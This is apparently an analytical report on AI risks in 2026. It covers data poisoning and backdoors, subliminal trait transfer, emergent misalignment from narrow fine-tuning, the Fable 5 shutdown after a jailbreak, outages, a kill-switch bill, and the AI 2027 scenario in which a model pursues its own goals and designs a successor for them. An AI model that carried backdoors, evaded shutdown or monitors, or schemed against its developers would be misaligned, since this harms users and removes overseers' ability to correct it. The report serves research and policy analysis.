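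However, finding a flaw first does not help much if attackers exploit it before users install the repair. Suppose a repair takes 30 days on average to reach a user, and attackers also need 30 days on average to exploit the flaw. If both times vary at random, as in the queue model, attackers exploit the flaw before the repair arrives half the time. If AI then cuts the average repair time to ten days and the attackers' average to one day, that share rises to 91%, even though repairs arrive sooner.

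The gap in that example is invented, but attackers' preparation can already be very short. The Center for AI Safety describes how researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to develop working attacks on a commercial refrigeration system in 28 minutes, for about $6. Repairs often have to wait for an administrator to install them. AI also writes many small, short-lived programs that may contain flaws no public catalogue will list.

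Several executives think defenders won't keep up with repairs. UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman no longer expects people to be able to fix every flaw, and that Anthropic's deputy security chief thinks there won't be enough time to repair critical infrastructure. Both companies sell AI that finds flaws, so these warnings may also help their sales. Even if defenders can't fix every flaw, they could still fix most of the dangerous ones.

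AI probably helps defenders most where one organisation controls both the code and its updates, as Mozilla and the large cloud companies do. It may help attackers more where repairs depend on volunteers, old versions are still in use or nobody checks minor systems. South Korea's banks had some minor systems that nobody was checking. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people without special skills hack with ease (Smalley, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, 2026). The banks have since hired more specialists and begun using AI tools to test their defences, which could help if the tests cover the brokers' portals and staff apps as well as the core banking systems.

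## How faults introduced in training pass to other models

The criminals behind the 2026 thefts used AI models that other people had trained. An attacker could also act much earlier, by tampering with the text a model learns from. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that misuse can enable misalignment in this way. Clare's model pairs misalignment with training and misuse with deployment, but here the misuse would happen before deployment and lead to the misalignment.

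Companies often build a new model from an old one, either by training the old one further (fine-tuning) or by training another model to imitate its answers (distillation). If the new model inherits the old one's faults, that is one more reason why models from different companies might make the same mistakes.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, then post-train it to be a helpful assistant that refuses dangerous requests. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can try to poison the pretraining data with documents that teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

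In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, as earlier research had assumed. For a large model, that share would be an impractical amount of text. They pretrained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

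With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, and with 100 it failed. As a control, the team gave the same models prompts without the trigger, and they wrote normally. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poison made up a tiny share of their data. Measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words, it was

250 documents × 1,680 tokens / 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016%

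The share was 0.0035% for the smallest models. If the attack had needed that share at every model size, poisoning the largest models would have taken about 5,400 documents.

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how often the attack succeeded.

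One person could write 250 web pages. But a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and the pretraining experiments did not test whether a backdoor would survive post-training. In a related experiment, further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence. The researchers built an agent that works through a computer's command line and poisoned only its pretraining data. The backdoor survived three clean stages of post-training. However, the poison made up as much as 0.1% of the data, roughly 600 times the share in the largest models of the earlier study, so it is still unclear whether 250 documents could plant a backdoor that lasts until a model's release.

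### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can try to filter out poisoned documents, but filtering only works if the text contains something to detect. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass a trait to another through data that contained no reference to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats the experiment. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and ask for its favourite animal. A control student trains on lists from a model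 that never received the instruction.

Most of the original findings held up. The effect was often stronger for politicians than for animals. One student based on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students trained on lists from a teacher with a preference for elephants named elephants less often than the control did, and a third model family, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

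Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass misalignment to another, as well as harmless traits such as a liking for owls. In their experiments, traits passed through computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

Cloud and colleagues have a mathematical explanation for why the subject of the data need not matter. In a simplified version, the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and Δ (delta) is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* describe how small changes in the parameters alter the model's answers to the number prompts. The teacher's answers then differ from the original model's by *J*Δ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its answers and the teacher's, its first small step points in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

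Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = |*J*Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so copying the teacher's numbers never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. The result doesn't show how far the student moves or whether it picks up a particular trait. It also depends on the student and teacher starting from the same parameters, because a model with different parameters has a different *J*.

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between unrelated models, which suggested that the risk was limited to models from the same family. Two studies from 2026 disagree about how common such transfer is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's own parameters. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the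 parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in about 50% of its answers under the prompt it had trained with, but in only 13% with no prompt, not far above the original model's 9%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer without LoRA, and between models that shared neither their starting parameters nor their training data. In the number experiments, transfer was usually much weaker between such models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did, and half of those students gained at least 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in their starting parameters and in the order of their training data, only 19% of students did so, and their median gain was less than one percentage point.

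Transfer was more reliable when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This suggests that a shared starting point may not be necessary, though it seems to help a great deal. However, most of Tang and colleagues' detailed tests used models of 160 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

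An attacker could also cause this kind of transfer deliberately. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into a poisoning attack. The attack worked across different models and against 11 defences that clean the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The researchers recommend auditing the finished model as well as its data.

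*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) also found that traits can transfer through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, though the transfer was strong for only two of the five traits tested. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model acquired a trait through the scores a judge model gave its answers. Removing the difference in scores between judges with and without the trait stopped the transfer. A developer that uses one model to judge another may therefore have to check the judge too, even if none of the judge's text enters the training data.

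### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In the third experiment, the fault appears after release. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answers ordinary coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. On subjects unrelated to code, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this broader misbehavior emergent misalignment.

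Customers do this kind of fine-tuning when they adapt a model to their own business, so a model can become misaligned during deployment even if its original developer made no mistake. This can also happen without the customer intending harm, since a company might accidentally train the model on bad code or advice.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. The best-known figure, a misalignment rate of 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. In control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. This suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

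In a large replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on secure or insecure code, then compared the two versions of each model on 240 unfinished sentences. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, three became misaligned in one of two training runs, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both. Those two each have more than 200 billion parameters, so the problem may be worse in larger models.

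The training data matter as well as the model's size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment in the much smaller Qwen3-32B, but bad medical advice made about 42% of its answers misaligned. Differences in training data may partly explain why *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, while Schreiber and Goldstein find it in few models. Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in answer length largely explained why a handful of good examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once.

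### Defences that may hide the fault

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Stopping early takes little extra work, but the customer has to test for misalignment during training. It also may not fully solve the problem, because one of the early-stopped models behaved much like the fully trained one under hostile prompts.

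A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can add its own protection. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared five methods in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. The best method mixed ordinary examples into the training data, selecting them by how differently aligned and misaligned models rated them. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a small amount of harmless fine-tuning afterwards can also reverse the misalignment.

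*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such repairs. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model seemed almost perfectly well behaved on the usual questions. But when they told it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled its training data, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. Further training on up to 10,000 good examples did not remove the problem.

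In another test, GPT-4o was trained on recipes that included poison only in the fish dishes. The model gave harmless answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The result was much like a backdoor, although no attacker had planted a trigger.

The same study casts doubt on one of the original controls, in which models trained on insecure code for teaching purposes had seemed safe. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples became misaligned when a prompt mentioned education. Inoculation prompting, a related defence, involves telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting. It lowered misalignment on ordinary questions, but similar cues could still trigger misaligned behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study in which this method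 made two of six models more willing to do what it was supposed to prevent.

Cleaner pretraining may do little to prevent misalignment from later fine-tuning on harmful data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers varied the text about AI in four models' pretraining data. All four, including models that had started out better behaved, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

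### Whether current models have these weaknesses

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or open-weight models that were no longer the best available by late 2026. There seem to be no published tests of emergent misalignment or subliminal learning in GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos 5. Such tests require training the model, which outside researchers often can't do. Van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat the original GPT-4.1 experiment because OpenAI no longer offered the fine-tuning it required.

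That restriction also protects people, because customers who cannot fine-tune a model cannot accidentally misalign it in this way. But the developer still trains the model, and may use other models to write or grade the training data.

These results give little reason to expect larger models to be safer. Poisoning them did not take more documents, and training on insecure code consistently produced emergent misalignment only in the largest open models. But current developers filter data and train models in ways these experiments did not reproduce, so it would be wrong to apply the percentages to their products.

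### From poisoned data to many models

Together, the experiments suggest a series of steps by which one attacker's documents could affect many derived models. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets about 250 documents into a developer's data | Partly shown | Much of the data comes from the public web, but Souly and colleagues added the documents themselves |
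| The documents plant a backdoor | Shown | This worked in models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| The backdoor survives post-training | Partly shown | It did in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, possibly with a much larger share of poison |
| The developer's tests miss it | Partly shown | Poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, but the studies did not use a leading developer's full set of tests |
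| Fine-tuned versions keep it | Partly shown | They start from the poisoned parameters, though clean training can weaken a backdoor |
| Models trained on its answers acquire it | Assumed | Preferences and general misalignment can pass this way, but the experiments did not pass on a backdoor from pretraining |
| Many derived models cause harm together | Assumed | There is no known case |

It is especially doubtful that a poisoned model would pass on its hidden behaviour through its answers. A company that trains another model on those answers would probably never use the trigger in its prompts, so the data might contain no example of the behaviour. Some of the behaviour might still pass on through subliminal learning. Draganov and colleagues planted password-triggered behaviour through generated data, but they designed the data to do so.

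If the whole chain did work, the backdoor would be a common cause of failure in every model that inherited it. It would also be worse than most shared faults, because anyone who knew the trigger could make many models fail on the same day, and could choose a day when responders were least able to cope. Failures from an ordinary flaw would be more spread out, since users would run into it at different times.

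### Why derived models are hard to recall

A developer can eventually shut down a model that it keeps on its own machines, as OpenAI did with the research model it had trained while its agents' message board was open. If the developer has released the model's weights, it can only take down the download page and publish a warning.

The original developer may not even know who has copies of the model. Suppose ten companies each build a model from the original, ten others build on each of those, and ten more on each of those, for a total of 1,110 derived models. If the developer and every later owner have an 80% chance of passing a warning on to each company that built on their model, about 51% of the owners in the last group will hear of the fault (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The documentation for a fine-tuned model may at least name the model it was built on. A model trained on another model's answers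 has its own parameters, and unless its maker kept records, nobody may be able to tell which model the answers came from.

Owners who do hear of the fault must then find out whether their own model has it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* how difficult this can be. In each of three runs, they trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original on filtered lists of numbers the first copy had generated, and continued in this way for ten generations. The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The share fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

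When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but a measurement of their internal activity still found the trait. The researchers needed the first models in the other chains to build that measurement, and the owner of a derived model would probably not have those models.

The trait was more likely to survive in these chains than in a random sample. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because more of their answers passed the filter, and every generation began from the same original model. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote so much text instead of numbers that few of its answers passed the filter, and the trait died out. Most real chains would also mix in data from other sources, which might dilute a trait or strengthen it. The experiment still shows that a model can test clean and carry the trait, and that an owner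 should test a model with the prompts it trained on as well as new ones.

Repair has the same difficulty. An owner can fine-tune a suspect model on good examples, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the fault may remain and appear only in response to certain cues. The safest remedy is to start again from a clean model and clean data, which means discarding the work already done and is possible only if a clean version exists. Some owners will decide that the risk is too small to justify this, especially if their customers depend on the model and it has never visibly gone wrong.

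## What happens when a widely used system fails or is switched off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and switched it off for all customers three days later. It also switched off Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it had given to selected defenders. Both models still worked, but the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using them, and the company had no quick way to tell which users were foreigners.

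### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Lutnick had not demanded a complete shutdown, but Anthropic cut everyone off because the order took effect at once and the company could not check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

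The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic wanted its product back, so its tests are not neutral evidence, but they are more specific than anything in the letter.

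The shutdown took a few hours. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post that reuses Anthropic's title, Willison (2026) describes a script that tried the model about once a minute. Fable 5 stopped working for him at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, and he got an error message with instructions to use the older Opus 4.8 instead. According to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, new sessions moved to the customer's default model or to Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors. Most customers therefore had a substitute the same evening.

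Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The order was meant to prevent misuse, but it also took the model away from defenders. Axios reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, but does not say how. On June 26 Lutnick exempted approved organisations. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

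Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total cost of the shutdown. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling Fable 5 "integral" to building and running the company's platform. A model seems unlikely to have become indispensable in three days, although a small company that had rebuilt its product around it might have lost real work.

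The benefit of the shutdown is just as hard to measure. Anthropic said in June that it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm. On the public evidence, the shutdown did more damage than the fault. But the government may have known something it did not disclose, and any attack that the shutdown prevented would not appear in the evidence.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so honest users became more likely to get the kind of refusals that hampered Hugging Face in mid-July.

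### What the CrowdStrike outage measured

The June suspension gives little evidence of what happens when institutions have relied on a system for years. The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, provides better measurements, although it involved no AI fault. CrowdStrike sells security software that many large organisations run on their Windows computers. At 04:09 UTC it sent out a small update describing new attack patterns. The update used 21 fields of data, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing field, it read memory outside the permitted range and crashed Windows.

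CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimates that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres. The software loaded early each time a computer started, so an affected machine could crash again before it received the repair. Staff often had to go to each machine and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike said about 97% of its Windows installations were back online by July 25.

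Recovery also depended on what each organisation did with its computers. Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its main rivals, cancelling about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with the changes. Parametrix, a firm that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the error, which lasted little more than an hour, cost the largest American companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion. That figure comes from a model, not from adding up actual losses.

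Some of this applies to AI services. A developer that hosts a model can change it for every customer at once, which is faster than sending updates to millions of computers. The customers whose disruption would do the most harm may also be a small share of the total, so a developer that counts only users could underestimate the harm from a fault. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages, and a developer could do the same with new versions of a model.

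Recovery should be easier with a hosted model, because the developer can restore the old version on its own machines without needing access to its customers' machines. A customer can often switch to another company's model, though it would have to check that its prompts and tools still work. If a large provider failed, its rivals might not have enough computing power to serve all the customers who switched at once.

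A subtle fault in an AI model could be much harder to detect than a crash, because the model may keep giving fluent answers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update that crashed its customers' computers after 78 minutes. If the update had instead made the software miss one attack in ten, the company would probably have taken far longer to withdraw it.

### Hidden dependence on the same supplier

Using AI from two developers helps only if they do not both depend on the same third company. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, prevented many people from reaching either ChatGPT or Claude, even though the models were working.

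According to Cloudflare, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors, and the program that read the file crashed because it exceeded a fixed limit. The outage began around 11:20 UTC. Cloudflare's systems rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some versions were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected a very large attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down at the same time, which made an attack seem more likely. Cloudflare had most traffic flowing again by 14:30 and everything working by 17:06.

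Suppose two AI services are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If both also rely on a network company that fails 0.1% of the time, its failures add nearly nine hours a year to that.

AI can also depend on systems that it helps to run. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which AI runs the water supply that cools the data centres it depends on. If the AI or the water supply failed, the other might fail too, and engineers could not restart the AI until they had restored the water without it. An operator could find such loops in advance by checking what each system needs to restart.

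### When switching off costs more than the risk

Switching off a misaligned or easily misused model limits the harm it can do, but it also harms everyone who uses the model properly, and the number of these users grows as the model spreads.

Let *p* be the chance that a fault causes serious harm before the developer can repair it, and *H* the size of that harm. Let *N* be the number of institutions that rely on the model, *c* what each loses per day without it, and *D* the number of days the repair takes. Switching off is the cheaper choice if

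*p* × *H* > *N* × *c* × *D*

In an invented example, a 5% chance of $2 billion in harm gives an expected harm of $100 million. The repair takes ten days, and each institution loses $20,000 a day without the model, or $200,000 in total. With 500 institutions, their combined loss equals the expected harm.

An older model that does 90% of the work would cut each institution's loss to $20,000 over the ten days. The break-even point would then be 5,000 institutions.

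| Institutions | Cost of switching off, no substitute | Cost with an older model as substitute | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20 million | $2 million | Switch off |
| 2,000 | $400 million | $40 million | Switch off only if there is a substitute |
| 10,000 | $2 billion | $200 million | Leave on |

The fault is the same in every row. A good substitute without the fault has the same effect here as cutting the number of dependent institutions by nine-tenths. If there is an even chance that the older model has inherited the fault, switching to it prevents only half the expected harm, and the break-even point falls to 2,500.

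The example assumes that the harm stays the same size as the model spreads. This is reasonable if one criminal wants help with one attack, but not if the model gives bad advice to everyone who uses it. In that case *H* also grows with *N*, so the number of institutions cancels out and the result depends on how much each one loses. That loss is also likely to rise over time, as staff who knew how to do the work without the model leave or forget.

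The losses from switching a model off also fall on different people than the harms from leaving it running. A bank that would lose its fraud detection for ten days might prefer that the developer leave the model running, even if that puts other people at risk. Money is a poor measure for comparing these losses and harms when lives are at stake.

The case for acting early follows from the same inequality. Kolt and colleagues argue that intervening in a complex system can become harder to justify over time, even as the evidence improves. They compare it to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. Suppose the model in the invented example has 100 users and the number doubles every month. An official who waits three months for better evidence will face 800 users and a cost of $160 million. The evidence would have to raise *p* from 5% to at least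 8% to justify the same decision.

By this reasoning, the government's timing in June was good, because few institutions can have depended on Fable 5 three days after its launch. The weak point of the government's decision was its evidence. An official who always acts early will switch off many models that would have done no harm, and developers may respond by hiding problems from officials.

### The kill-switch proposal

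On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The bill, described in Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to use that ability.

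Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a bill covering systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company also offers the system as a hosted service and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Triggers for an order include a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors or gets unauthorised access to its own parameters, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. An order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell the company to restrict some users or disable one capability. They could also require it to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

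The bill's backup requirement is probably its most useful part, since a substitute made the largest difference in the worked example. Graduated orders would also have improved on the process used in June, which Anthropic complained was neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts. But the bill's triggers mostly concern misalignment, and the June order concerned misuse. The bill would apparently have left Commerce free to use export controls again. It might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either, because its emergency powers generally apply outside controlled tests.

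Those export controls rest on uncertain law. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agency reviewed the June order, and that the official in charge of export controls said no review was required. Commerce alone can therefore have a model switched off in an evening, at least until a court rules otherwise.

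Critics doubt that officials would use a kill switch well. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the government was very unlikely to be able to use it to stop a cyber intrusion immediately. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. The first point is persuasive for an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face, but weaker for a fault that lasts for weeks. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it is unclear who would pull the switch, what it would shut off and when. The bill does name an official and list triggers, but a phrase such as "a goal its developer never intended" could describe many ordinary bugs.

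The objection about open-weight models is more basic, because no order to a developer can stop the copies that other people have downloaded. The bill would not cover a company that publishes a model without hosting it. Goemans and colleagues add that using more computing power on each task can partly compensate for a weaker model, and they cite a small open-weight model that matched a larger OpenAI model this way. An attacker who lost a hosted model could therefore switch to an open one and pay to run it for longer.

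In the worked example, suppose 60% of the expected harm would move to open-weight copies. Shutting down the hosted model would then prevent $40 million of harm instead of $100 million, and the break-even point without a substitute would fall from 500 institutions to 200. Honest customers would still bear the full cost of the shutdown, although it would stop fewer than half of the attacks.

This weakens the case for shutdown as a defence against misuse more than as a defence against misalignment. An agent running on its developer's computers stops when those computers are shut down, unless it has copied itself elsewhere. An off switch would also matter most for the strongest models, which open-weight models have usually taken months to match. The switch still has to work, however, and OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down every version of its research model.

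NDTV, citing an Axios report, says the idea has support in both parties and from some in the industry, while experts question whether shutting down all AI systems would be practical. Few people would need to shut them all down, and the harder decision is likely to be whether to switch off one model while thousands of hospitals and banks are using it.

### Acting on a wrong answer

A system can also fail while it appears to work. According to a CNN report summarised by other outlets, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's mistake in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii asked the chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship carried parts for a nuclear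 weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

Commanders treated it like any other report. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely, found that AI had produced the contents, and called off the operation.

All the published accounts rely on CNN's story, which cites four unnamed sources, so they don't independently confirm it. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said the false report "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* has "nuclear arms" in its headline, although the false report was about components. The sequence of events is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to treat it as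 established.

If the account is right, the mistake began as an ordinary malfunction, with no sign of misalignment or misuse. It became dangerous when a second use of AI put the chatbot's guess into the standard format of a formal report, which officers reasonably expect a person to have checked. People stopped the operation because they still had time to look at the underlying evidence. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

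A chatbot's error could be more persuasive during a cyber incident than at other times. Suppose a chatbot wrongly reports that a foreign government is attacking a country's banks, and officials think such a report is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Normally they might put the chance of such an attack at 1%, and the report would raise it to about 17%. If the banks had just gone offline, they might start at 30%, and the same report would raise it to about 90%.

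That calculation is sound only if the report contains new evidence. A chatbot given the morning's news and the officials' own messages may just repeat their suspicion in more confident language. It would then be about as likely to produce the same report whether the claim was true or false, so the officials should stay at 30%. They may not be able to tell whether the report contains new evidence, particularly if the specialists who could trace the claim are busy restoring the banks.

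Cloudflare's engineers had direct access to their own systems, yet they suspected an attack when the cause was an oversized file. A government judging another country's actions would know less and could do more damage by being wrong. Big Technology, a newsletter, points out that somebody could also fake an attack to provoke a response. Officers who remember the cargo ship might instead dismiss a true warning because a chatbot helped to write it.

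Analysts could mark which parts of a report came from a chatbot and link each claim to its source. This would take little time and show commanders what to check first. But TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel have used the Pentagon's own AI service, so most reports might soon carry the mark, and officers might stop noticing it.

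## Scenarios of a catastrophe across several stages and how to judge them

Most of the incidents of 2026 crossed one or two boundaries between stages. Some researchers describe much longer chains, in which a fault from training, a theft or an attack, and society's dependence on AI make one another worse. None of these chains has run to its end, so nobody can check them against past cases. Readers can still judge a chain by asking which of its steps have already happened, how strongly each step depends on the one before, and what evidence supports the links.

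### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples of catastrophic harm. An existential risk is worse, because it threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides existential risks from AI into decisive risks, which involve one overwhelming event, and accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until a further shock brings it down.

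A hypothetical country has 100 units of spare capacity for handling disruptions. Each disruption uses up 10 units, and the country rebuilds 5 a month. It recovers fully if disruptions come every two months, but if they come every month, it loses a net 5 units a month and has 40 left after a year. It could then no longer absorb a shock that uses up 50 units, though it could have at the start. An inquiry that examined only the final shock would miss the earlier losses, which were most of the cause.

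The outcome in this example depends on whether repair keeps up with damage. People also learn from disruptions, as when OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to stop its cyber tests. Small harms won't accumulate if most failures lead to repairs of this kind, but they will if the same people have to deal with each new failure before they have finished with the last.

*Dimensional Characterization* makes a related distinction between linear and non-linear pathways. In a linear pathway, a criminal gets help from a model and carries out an attack. In a non-linear one, minor failures interact in a complex, tightly connected system and cause a disaster, even though each part seems to work as intended. The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called such disasters "normal accidents". A company that tests its model thoroughly may prevent many linear harms and still know little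 about the non-linear ones, because those depend on systems it does not own.

### AI 2027

The best-known scenario with overlapping failures is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research. In early 2027, China steals the parameters of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. The theft narrows OpenBrain's lead and gives the company more reason to hurry.

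OpenBrain then builds Agent-3 and Agent-4, relying more on AI each time. Agent-4 does not have the goals its developers wanted, and it sets out to design a successor that will serve its own goals. Meanwhile, the company releases a cheaper model, and businesses adopt it quickly. When researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, a committee has to decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only months behind.

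The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, the next model wins the trust of the government and the armed forces, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company restricts Agent-4 and builds models that are easier to supervise.

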